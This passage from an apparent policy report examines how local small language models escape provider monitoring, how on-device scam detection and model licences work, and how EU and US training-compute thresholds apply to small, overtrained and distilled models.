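Apple has a similar arrangement. According to Cuevas in *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model*, Apple Intelligence takes up about 7 GB, and users can turn it off. In 2025 Apple also opened its on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters, to other companies' apps. Apple controls the operating system and the main app store, so it can update the model or remove an app that misuses it. Like Google, it can do this without reading what people type.

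The two companies differ more in how they treat requests that are too hard for the device. Google (2024) described sending these to its ordinary cloud infrastructure, which it monitors for unauthorised access and misuse. Apple built a separate system, Private Cloud Compute, designed to delete each request after answering it and to prevent Apple's own staff from reading it. To protect privacy, Apple therefore gave up most of the logging and investigation steps that running a model on its own servers makes possible.

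### What outsiders can measure about user-run models

Nobody has a central record of how people use the models they download. Download counts show roughly which models are popular, but not what people do with them. Surveys can reach ordinary users, but someone who uses a model for fraud is unlikely to answer honestly.

Researchers can also look for model servers on the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, runs as a server that normally accepts requests only from the same computer. Some owners change this setting, perhaps to reach the model from their phone, and leave the server open to everyone. Researchers can then scan internet addresses, find the servers that respond and request a list of their models.

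The security research groups SentinelLABS and Censys did this for 293 days and published the results in January 2026 as *Silent Brothers*. They found about 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries, on home connections as well as in data centres. Nearly half advertised that their models could use tools, for instance to run code or contact other services.

The scan's count of 175,000 is a poor estimate of how many people run models locally. The scan can't find computers that use the normal setting, which are probably the great majority, or computers that are offline. It may also count some computers more than once, since home internet addresses change. The servers it finds belong to people who chose an unusual setting or made a mistake, so their choice of models may not be typical.

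The scan doesn't reveal prompts either. A server with a coding model could belong to a student or a criminal. Strangers can use an open server too, so investigators who identify the owner may still not know who made a harmful request. These surveys are more useful for warning owners that anyone on the internet can use their computer.

### What an employer can see

An employer may be better able than a model's developer to monitor models on office computers. A company that pays for a hosted model can usually get usage records from the provider, and its network staff can see connections to the provider's servers. A local model produces neither. Underhill (2026), in *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot*, warns companies about this loss of visibility.

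A local agent has to open files, start programs or connect to other computers, and a company's ordinary security software can record all of these actions. If an employee only asks a local chatbot to rewrite a letter, the software may detect nothing except a busy processor. The software's records may not show that a model chose an agent's action, but it can still raise an alarm when a program copies the customer database at three in the morning.

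An employer can also restrict what an agent can do. It can give the agent access to only one folder, run it in an isolated part of the computer, or require a person's approval before it sends an email. Ansari found that retraining a model can remove its built-in restrictions but leave external controls in place. The employer is therefore in a stronger position than the developer, because the employer doesn't have to trust the model or know which version an employee downloaded.

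All of this depends on the company managing the computer, so it won't work on an employee's own laptop, and a small business may have nobody to set it up. Employers also look mainly for harm to themselves. A company might quickly notice an agent that leaks its designs but miss an employee who uses a local model to write fake reviews of a competitor.

### The privacy cost of hosted monitoring

Some businesses run models locally to keep sensitive data private, and individuals have reasons to do the same. To find a few people who misuse a hosted model, the provider has to run its checks on everyone, including people asking about an illness, a divorce or a problem at work. The logs that help an investigator can also leak, and a court or government may demand them.

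Even a good classifier will expose many innocent people to review. Suppose, as an invented example, that a service has a million accounts, of which 100 are abusive. If its classifier flags 90% of the abusive accounts and only 1% of the others, it will flag 90 abusive accounts and 9,999 innocent ones. Staff who read all the flagged conversations would read those of about 111 innocent customers for every abusive one. Real providers use several rounds of checks to lower this ratio, but they can't eliminate the problem because misuse is rare compared with ordinary use.

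Ansari acknowledges that monitoring individual requests affects people's privacy much more directly than monitoring a company's training runs, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. In 2024, Google promoted Gemini Nano as a way to handle some of people's most sensitive tasks locally rather than in the cloud.

For most uses of small models, the loss of monitoring does society very little harm. A provider that read every local summary and shopping list would find almost nothing worth acting on. The loss matters mostly for a small number of harmful uses, and it matters more as local models become able to help with more serious ones. The loss is therefore a weak reason to object to local use in general.

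### Cheap models as monitors

Small models also reduce the computation needed for monitoring. At 2N FLOP per token, a 1-billion-parameter classifier that reads everything a 70-billion-parameter model processes adds only 1.4% to the computation. If an 8-billion-parameter model then rereads the most suspicious 5%, that adds another 0.6%. A host can therefore check every request with about 2% more computation. Phones can run these checks too, so they can look for scams in messages that no company can read.

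Scams make up more than half of the crimes in Singapore and have cost victims there over S$4 billion since 2019, according to Post Today's *สิงค์โปร์จับมือ Google พัฒนาโมเดล AI ตรวจจับสแกมเมอร์ผ่านข้อความ* (2026). Many scammers use encrypted messaging apps, whose messages can't be checked in the cloud. On 14 October 2026, Google DeepMind and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, announced a detector that runs on the phone instead. Geewax and de Andrés write in *On-Device AI Against Scams* (2026) that it uses small versions of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, and sends no data to the cloud.

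GovTech released a test version, an Android app called AntiScam Pango, on 4 November. When an SMS, WhatsApp or Telegram message arrives, the app reads the preview text in the phone's notification. To save battery power, the Gemma model analyses the message only if a simple filter first finds signs of risk. If the model classifies the message as a probable scam, the app warns the user and explains why. The app doesn't block or delete anything (Radar Digital, *AntiScam Pango*, 2026).

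According to Pango's official help page *Are there messages the app might miss?*, the app can't check messages in muted chats and may miss those that arrive while the user already has the conversation open. It also doesn't check other messaging services, including Signal and WeChat. Radar Digital reports that the app mainly recognises scams in English and needs a phone with at least 6 GB of memory, which rules out some of the cheapest phones.

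Post Today gives its accuracy as 89%, but that could mean that it catches 89% of scams, that 89% of its warnings are correct, or something else. The difference matters because most messages are harmless, so even a tool that catches 89% of scams could produce mostly false alarms. GovTech's *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots* says that too many false alarms make people lose trust in a system. A false alarm on the phone only distracts the user for a moment, but on a hosted service it can lead to a stranger reading a private conversation or a customer losing an account.

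The detector works at the victim's end, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a hosted model or a model on the scammer's laptop wrote the message. This makes up for some of the monitoring that providers lose when scammers run their own models, but it protects only people who install the app and doesn't identify the scammer. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes similar warnings in the company's messaging app, where an on-device model checks for suspicious patterns as a conversation develops.

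A program that reads private messages can also be used for surveillance. When Google announced a feature in 2024 that would listen for scams during phone calls, the cryptographer Matthew Green worried that networks might one day require proof that a phone had scanned a call. nadim.computer's *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024) replied that checking a call on the phone doesn't imply reporting it to anyone. The critique contrasts Google's feature with Apple's 2021 plan to scan people's devices for child sexual abuse material, which included reporting from the start. Apple dropped that plan after strong opposition.

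This distinction is sound, but it depends on what the software does with the result, which a vendor can change in an update. AntiScam Pango currently sends a suspicious message to GovTech only if the user chooses to report it, and shows them what it will send. An optional setting, off by default, shares general information about scam patterns without the messages themselves, according to Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?*. Radar Digital reports that the app may also send technical data it needs to operate. If a later version reported suspicious messages automatically, the government would learn what people had received, even if the model were unchanged and still ran entirely on the phone.

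## Usage policies and licences after the weights are released

A developer can set rules for how people use its model even if it can't see what they do with it. The licence for a downloaded model can ban the same uses as the terms of service for a hosted one, but enforcing the two is very different.

### How the rules bind a user

Terms of service are a contract between a company and an account holder. If the company thinks a customer has broken them, it can close the account the same day without going to court. A customer who disagrees has to appeal or sue.

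A user who breaks a licence already has the weights, so the developer has to start the dispute, relying on either copyright or contract. Under copyright law, a licence is permission to use a protected work, and a user who goes beyond that permission infringes the copyright. But copyright normally protects things that people create, and a model's weights are produced by an automatic training process, so it isn't settled whether copyright covers them. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights", without specifying which rights.

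A contract binds only people who agree to it, so Meta's licence agreement treats use of the model as acceptance, as well as clicking "I Accept". Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* also treats use as acceptance. Someone who copied the file from a colleague and never saw the licence could dispute that they had agreed to it.

### Fake reviews on a hosted model and on a laptop

Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3.1 bans fake reviews. For example, a marketing agency would violate the policy if it used the model to write 500 enthusiastic fake reviews of a client's restaurant.

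If the agency uses a closed model whose developer has a similar ban, all its requests come from one account. The developer may notice that one customer seems to be writing as 500 different diners. It then has logs as proof and can close the account.

If the agency runs Llama 3.1 8B on an office computer instead, enforcement can fail at each stage.

- Detection. Meta receives no requests. The review site may notice that hundreds of new accounts love the same restaurant, but the reviews don't show which model wrote them, and the site has little reason to contact Meta. The likeliest informant is a former employee.
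- Proof. Meta would have to show that the text came from Llama and not from another model or a paid writer, that the agency produced it, and that the agency had accepted the licence. The best evidence is on the agency's own computer, and the licence gives Meta no right to inspect it.
- Remedy. Meta can end the licence, and the agency must then delete the model. If it doesn't, Meta can sue in California, where the licence requires disputes to be heard. That may not worry an agency in another country. Meta would also struggle to show a financial loss, since the model was free.

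Even if Meta won, the agency could download Qwen3-8B, whose licence has no rule about fake reviews. The review site can delete the reviews, and the authorities can fine the agency where fake reviews are illegal, without either of them knowing which model the agency used.

A cloud company that hosts Llama has the logs, but Meta sets the usage policy. Databricks, for example, offers several Llama models, links to Meta's licences and policies, and tells customers that they are responsible for complying with them.

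### What the licences of small models require

| Models | Licence | Banned uses | Do the bans cover modified versions? | Can the developer end use for misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | Meta's own | A long list, in a separate policy | Yes | Yes, and the user must then delete the model |
| Gemma before version 4 | Google's own | A list in a separate policy, plus anything illegal | Yes, including some models trained on Gemma's output | Yes, and the user must then delete the model and its derivatives |
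| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None | No bans to pass on | No |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | None | No bans to pass on | No |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 plus a usage policy | Anything illegal | Unclear | OpenAI says it can't revoke access |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | No bans to pass on | No |

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has nearly the same terms as the Llama 3.2 version. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must include a copy of the agreement, which binds the new user to the same policy. A company also needs separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. That rule affects only a few very large companies and does not address misuse.

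Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still apply to the older Gemma models, go further by requiring people who redistribute a model to include Google's restrictions in their own agreements as an enforceable provision. The terms also cover distillation. If someone trains another model on Gemma's output so that it performs like Gemma, the new model is a "Model Derivative" under the same restrictions. Google would find it hard to prove that a model was trained this way, because the model may have a different design and share none of Gemma's parameters.

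Google also reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes someone is breaking the terms. This could work on a hosted service, but Google has no way to restrict a copy running on a disconnected laptop.

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses. People who pass on the model must include the licence, keep the credits and mark the files they changed. The copyright permission is irrevocable, so a developer can't withdraw it over how someone uses the model. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b*, OpenAI chose the same licence as many Chinese open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.

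OpenAI adds a usage policy to gpt-oss, its family of two open-weight models, and its help page says the Apache licence's permissions are subject to that policy. But the policy is only two sentences long. In one, OpenAI hopes for safe, responsible and democratic use, and in the other, the user agrees to obey the law, which they have to do anyway. The smaller model's copy originally named the larger model, until *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*, by dkundel-openai and Enes, corrected it.

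The policy is also easy to separate from the model. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user Kenan023214 removed the policy file from a copy of the smaller model (*Delete USAGE_POLICY*). The user may have meant no harm, but people who download that copy may never see the policy. NVIDIA's *GPT-OSS-120B* download page puts the larger model under NVIDIA's own licence and lists Apache 2.0 as additional information. So two people can have the same model under different terms, depending on where they got it.

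OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access.

### The move to permissive licences in 2026

Google and Meta both dropped use restrictions from their new small models in 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), published on 2 April, announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0. Google said it wanted to give developers clear terms so that they could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Checking what people did with all of those would have been a huge job, although Google doesn't give this as a reason.

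Meta followed on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for local use, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's page for the quantised version, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, describes illegal use as "out of scope", states that the model is not intended for people under 18, and mentions a usage policy. But a statement about intended use is weaker than a licence condition, and Meta can't check the age of someone running the model at home.

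Meta kept more control over a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a custom licence for an 816-billion-parameter model, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. The wording suggests that Meta is protecting its revenue. A licence can do this fairly well because the companies that might owe Meta money are large, visible and legally advised.

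### Apps that use a vendor's model

Apple has acceptable-use requirements for apps that call its on-device model, and Google asks web developers to acknowledge its list of prohibited uses before they use the model built into Chrome. These rules bind developers, who could lose an account, a product and usually a business if they break them.

The developer policy for Meta's AI glasses, updated in September 2026, covers anyone who uses the platform, whether or not they publish an app. If a developer breaks the policy, Meta can disable their account without having to prove anything in court or ask anyone to delete a file.

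A vendor's threat to enforce its usage policy is strongest when the vendor also controls how apps reach customers. An iPhone app removed from Apple's store loses most of its potential users at once. A website that uses Chrome's built-in model has no store listing, so Google would have to block the site or change the browser to enforce its policy.

Punishing app makers does little to stop people from misusing their apps. If our marketing agency writes its fake reviews with an ordinary writing app that runs on the phone's own model, the app maker has done nothing wrong, and both it and Apple might never see the text. Vendors can more easily deal with an app whose whole purpose is harmful, such as one advertised as a fake-review generator, because the purpose is visible in the app itself.

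### Model-sharing sites and app stores

Most people get open-weight models from a website. The site has its own contract with uploaders, so it can refuse to host a model without having to enforce the developer's licence. It could remove a model retrained to produce fraud kits, for example, even if the original was released under Apache 2.0. Judging a public model page, with its name, description and examples, is also much easier than finding out what someone does with a file in private.

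Removing a model from a site stops only new downloads from that site. Meta's Hugging Face page for the quantised Muse Glimmer showed 136,783 downloads in a month. Some of these are surely repeats, but if Hugging Face had taken the model down at the end of that month, tens of thousands of people could still have had a working copy, and any of them could have shared it. The largest version is under 20 GB and fits on a cheap USB stick. The larger Muse Spark Open was available on its first day from four download sites and through seven hosting services, so one company's refusal to offer it would have made little difference.

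App stores also have some control over models that people run themselves. An app that downloads Qwen and runs it on an iPhone normally has to pass Apple's review, even though Apple didn't develop the model. On an ordinary computer, people can avoid such a review by installing a program such as llama.cpp directly from its developers and loading any compatible file. App stores are therefore most useful for oversight on phones, which can run only the smallest models.

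These sites and stores can make a harmful model harder to find, which may put off a casual user. But someone who already has the file, or knows someone who does, doesn't need to use them.

### Which licences count as open source in the EU

A licence also affects the developer's legal duties. The EU's AI Act exempts the providers of some open-source models from part of its rules for general-purpose models. Section 4 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains who qualifies. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

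To qualify, a developer must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and it must not charge for the model. The Commission gives these examples:

| Condition set by the developer | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer, or share copies under the same terms | Allowed |
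| Users must verify their identity, for safety or security | Allowed, if it doesn't unfairly discriminate |
| Users may not use the model in areas where it would pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights | Allowed, if the ban is proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory |
| Research or non-commercial use only | Disqualifies |
| No redistribution | Disqualifies |
| Extra permission needed above a certain number of users | Disqualifies |
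| Businesses pay while academics use the model for free | Disqualifies, as monetisation |
| Users must hand over personal data for purposes other than security | Disqualifies, as monetisation |

The 700-million-user rule alone disqualifies Llama. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. The OSAI Index, a European database of open models, lists the Llama 4 licence as not recognised by the Open Source Initiative, the best-known body for approving open-source licences.

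It is harder to tell whether the older Gemma terms qualify for the exemption. They have no fee and no limit on the number of users, so the answer depends on the uses they ban. In one paragraph of the guidelines, the Commission wants no restrictions on use beyond attribution and sharing under the same terms, but in another it accepts narrow safety restrictions. A ban on helping to build weapons would probably be acceptable, but a ban on fake reviews might not be, because the harm is less serious. A developer who wants to be sure of the exemption can choose Apache 2.0, so the rules slightly favour licences with no usage policy.

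The exemption removes the developer's duties to keep technical documentation for the authorities, to give documentation to companies that build on the model, and to appoint a representative in the EU. The developer still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the model's training data. None of the waived duties involves monitoring users, so the exemption has almost no effect on what anyone can learn about how the model is used.

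The Commission's approval of identity checks matters more for oversight, because a developer could ask people to verify who they are before downloading a risky model and still keep the exemption. The developer would then know who got the first copies, but might not know who got later ones, because the licence must let recipients pass the model on.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, however permissive its licence. The EU presumes a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than a certain amount of compute. According to the Commission's FAQ, the provider must have all the usual documentation and also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Tracking and reporting incidents is awkward for providers of open-weight models because many incidents may happen on computers they can't see, so they may learn about them from the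 news.

### Whether developers enforce their licences

There is very little public evidence that developers enforce model licences against misuse. In December 2025, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models rated Meta on 100 measures of openness in its *Meta Transparency Report*. Meta got credit for publishing a list of prohibited uses, but none for explaining how it enforces the list, disclosing how often it has done so, or having a public process for reporting misuse.

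Meta didn't say whether it enforced its policy, although a company could have earned the two enforcement points just by admitting that it didn't. Stanford's entries on enforcement contain no case of Meta ending someone's licence for misuse. Meta may have sent private warnings that led some users to stop, but without figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the threat of termination has ever changed what anyone did.

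### What a usage policy can still do

The best argument for usage policies is that most organisations try to follow the rules. The security company CrowdStrike reproduces Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* in its product documentation, even though Meta would probably never sue it over a missing notice. A company like this has customers, auditors and a legal department. If the licence bans a use, an employee who objects to a project can point to the ban, and the company's lawyers will probably take it seriously. This matters most for uses that are harmful but legal. Meta's Llama 3.1 policy, for example, bans presenting the model's output as human-written, which many countries allow in at least some situations. A company using an Apache-licensed model would have no such rule to follow.

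Licences also set out who pays when something goes wrong. Meta provides Llama without any warranty and limits its own liability. If a restaurant harmed by our agency's reviews sued Meta, the licence would let Meta demand that the agency cover the cost. Apache 2.0 also excludes warranties and limits liability, so developers can get that kind of protection without a list of banned uses. Unlike Meta's licence, it doesn't include a general promise by users to cover claims about their own use, but that promise is worth little if the agency has no money or Meta can't find it.

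None of this stops someone who means to do harm. A person planning a fraud is already willing to break the criminal law, which carries much heavier penalties than the loss of a free licence. They can ignore Meta's terms or choose a model without usage restrictions. That model doesn't have to be worse, since Google and Meta now release small models under Apache 2.0, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.

Moving from Meta's older licence to Apache 2.0 probably changes very little about deliberate misuse by individuals. The lost restrictions matter more for businesses that would have obeyed them, especially where the law doesn't ban the same uses. Governments could make more of those uses illegal. Such laws would cover every model and wouldn't depend on a developer noticing a breach. The authorities would still have to find the people responsible, but unlike Meta enforcing a licence, they can demand records,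 search premises and work with police in other countries.

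## What training-compute thresholds count and what small models change

Unlike a licence, which binds the people who use a model, a training-compute threshold binds the developer, often before anyone else has a copy. It applies in the same way whether the model runs in a data centre or on a laptop. But whether a model meets the threshold depends only on the compute used to train it, which is usually low for a small model.

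### The thresholds in force

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | All of the above, plus notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft |
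| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; large companies must also publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks |
| New York, amended RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Much like California's, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Much like New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

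The EU's lower threshold comes from the European Commission's guidelines and is only indicative. The rules don't cover a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech, but they can cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³. The upper threshold is in the AI Act itself. A provider that expects a model to pass it must tell the Commission within two weeks, even if training hasn't finished. The provider can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make it safe.

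These duties have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market then, including both Llamas in the worked example, have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

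The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the pattern in the United States. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish basic facts about the model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. The state can fine only these larger developers, by up to $1 million per violation. According to a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), only a few models were above 10²⁶ FLOP.

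New York rewrote its frontier AI law in March 2026 to follow California's closely. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the remaining differences, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a possible $3 million penalty for repeat violations. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when its governor signed a bill that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first to require independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers release their leading models across the country.

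Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, whose duties vary with developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By early December there were three serious proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

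A power to block a release matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Whether such a power would cover small models depends on how Congress defines an advanced model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American bills often use a high training-compute threshold, and a threshold like California's would exclude small models.

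### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

Small size keeps a model's training compute low, but overtraining raises it. People sometimes conflate these two effects when they say that running costs push developers towards small models and that small models therefore fall below the thresholds.

The 8B Llama took an estimated 2 to 5.5 times as much training compute as a compute-optimal model of the same quality would have. So a developer who overtrains a small model to save on running costs gets closer to a legal compute threshold than one who trains a bigger model of the same quality.

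Two of the examples in the European Commission's guidelines show how large this effect can be. One is a language model with 600 million parameters, whose developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The smaller model is above the threshold of 10²³ FLOP for a general-purpose model. The other has 3.8 billion parameters, more than six times as many, but its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training compute comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. A developer who followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter could train a model with almost 29 billion parameters before reaching 10²³ FLOP.

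Rearranging the formula shows the second effect. A model reaches a compute threshold when its training tokens equal the threshold divided by 6N, where N is its number of parameters.

| Parameters | Tokens to reach 10²³ | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28 trillion | 2,800 trillion | 28,000 trillion |
| 8 billion | 2.1 trillion | 208 trillion | 2,080 trillion |
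| 30 billion | 0.56 trillion | 56 trillion | 560 trillion |
| 70 billion | 0.24 trillion | 24 trillion | 240 trillion |

Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, a very large dataset, but an 8-billion-parameter model would need almost six times as much data to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Small models therefore stay well below that threshold even when they are overtrained. Overtraining does take most useful small language models well above the 10²³ threshold, so the EU requires their developers to provide at least a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, even if an open-source licence exempts them from the other requirements.

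The largest models that fit on a gaming card come closer to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for presumed systemic risk. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two-thirds of that threshold. With a bigger dataset, or a lot of further training after the main run, such a model could pass 10²⁵ and still run at home. It would remain far below 10²⁶, which is why even a rich company's small models fall outside the American laws. Google's revenue is many times $500 million, but it would have to train the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on more than 500 trillion tokens before SB 53 applied to that model.

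A model below a threshold isn't necessarily small, though. DeepSeek-V3's main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Kimi K2's about 3.0 × 10²⁴, counting only active parameters. Both are under the EU's upper threshold, although the models are far too big for a laptop. Training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which uses all its parameters for every token, took more than three times that threshold.

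### How the EU counts distillation

A small model can get much of its ability from a larger teacher model, so it matters a great deal whether the teacher's compute counts toward a threshold. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines answers this, but the answer is easy to misread because the annex uses two different totals.

For the 10²³ threshold, the provider counts only compute that directly changes the model's own parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it counts "cumulative" compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. The Commission gives specific rules for this cumulative total.

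- If the model learned from synthetic data that isn't public, the provider counts the compute used to generate it, including any data it threw away.
- If the provider built the model from existing parameters, for example by merging two models or starting from an old one, it counts the compute used to train those parameters.
- The provider doesn't count the compute used to train a teacher for distillation. It also leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the generation of synthetic data that anyone can get.

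The student's compute total therefore excludes the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute the teacher uses to generate the student's training data. Someone who reads only one of these rules could wrongly conclude either that distillation adds nothing to the total or that the teacher's training counts too.

Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text and one trillion tokens written by a teacher with 400 billion active parameters. The teacher's own developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens.

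| Step | FLOP | Counts towards 10²³? | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student on 16 trillion tokens | 7.7 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| Generating one trillion tokens with the teacher | 8 × 10²³ | No | Yes, unless the data is public |
| Training the teacher | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | No | No |

The student's total counted toward the upper threshold is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 16% of the limit. Half of that comes from generating text with the teacher, though that text makes up only one in sixteen training tokens. Including the teacher's own training would raise the total to more than seven times the limit.

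The rule about discarded data can matter more than the student's size. A developer who wants only the best solutions to hard problems might keep one in twelve. The teacher would then have to generate twelve trillion tokens to supply one trillion. That would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and push this 8-billion-parameter model's total past 10²⁵. Heavy filtering is the most plausible way for a model of that size to reach that total.

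If the developer published the teacher's text, the compute used to generate it would no longer count toward the total, although the student would be just as capable. The Commission excludes this compute because other people's public data may contain synthetic text that nobody can identify. If the teacher is a competitor's hosted model, the student's developer has to estimate the compute without knowing the teacher's size. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% and asks providers to document their assumptions, but an outsider could easily be wrong by more than that.

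Whether a small model exceeds the compute limit depends partly on whether it reuses a larger model's parameters. A developer can make a small model by deleting parts of a large one and retraining what is left. Under the Commission's rules, the compute used to train the original then counts. A small model made this way from the teacher in the example would be far over the limit, even though a distilled student of the same size and quality would be far under it.

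There are still decent reasons to leave out the compute used to train the teacher. The student's developer often can't find out how much was used, and counting it would put every student of a leading model above the threshold, including a 300-million-parameter model that can barely summarise a text message. The drawback is that a student may learn some of the abilities that made its teacher a regulated model, while the count includes only the compute used to teach the student.

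New York's first text took the opposite approach and covered any model derived from a frontier model through distillation, whatever the student's own compute. As Cooley explains, the March 2026 amendment removed this rule and adopted California's definition almost word for word. That definition includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) but doesn't mention teachers or synthetic data, so a company could reasonably argue that the teacher's work doesn't count. This hardly matters for small models, which would be far below 10²⁶ even with that work included. In the example above, the teacher would have to generate more than 120 trillion tokens for the total to reach that threshold.

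### When someone else modifies the model

People who download a model can retrain it, and the result may behave very differently from the original. The European Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if they change the original significantly. Its rule of thumb is that the extra training must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

If the number of parameters stays the same, a third of the compute means a third of the tokens. For the 8B Llama, that is five trillion tokens, far more than anyone needs to adapt a model to a new job or weaken its refusals. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the test now and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

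The Commission chose a fraction so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Under a fixed limit, someone could completely retrain a small model without reaching the limit, while a light adjustment to a huge model might exceed it. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is instead fixed at a third of 10²³ FLOP for most models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk.

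SB 53 seems to place even fewer limits on people who modify existing models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations of computing power, and lightly retraining somebody else's frontier model takes less than that. The law firm Cooley nevertheless advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the nearly identical New York law applies to them.

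Quantisation doesn't help a developer avoid a threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever its provider does to it after the main training run, so a four-bit copy of a model with systemic risk has the same status as the original. Training with less precise numbers doesn't reduce the compute total either, because every operation counts equally, whatever its precision.

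### Puri's evidence that models are shrinking

How much these gaps matter depends on how quickly smaller models catch up with larger ones in ability. Puri, of the research organisation RAND, downloaded scores for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face. Each score is an average of six tests of skills such as reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that scored above a given level and found the size below which a quarter of them fell.

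For an average score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. Puri found a similar trend for four other scores between 30% and 50%, and for each test separately. Meta's Llama models also improved at every size, and their scores partly converged at around 45%.

Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to such tests, so high scores may not mean the models are useful. The size cutoff for the smallest quarter of models also depends on which models people upload, and it would fall if hobbyists posted hundreds of variants of one good small model. The data is old by the standards of late 2026, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%. But other evidence supports the same conclusion, including the speed at which models that run on a single gaming graphics card have caught up with earlier leading models.

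The bigger limitation here is that Puri measured size, while the legal thresholds count training compute. Overtraining lets a model shrink without its training compute falling. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens in 2023, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The following year it trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The parameter count fell by a factor of almost nine, but the training compute fell by only 14%. A tenfold fall in size could therefore leave a threshold working about as well as before. The smaller size still matters a great deal for where people can run the model, and so for monitoring.

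### Would lower thresholds help?

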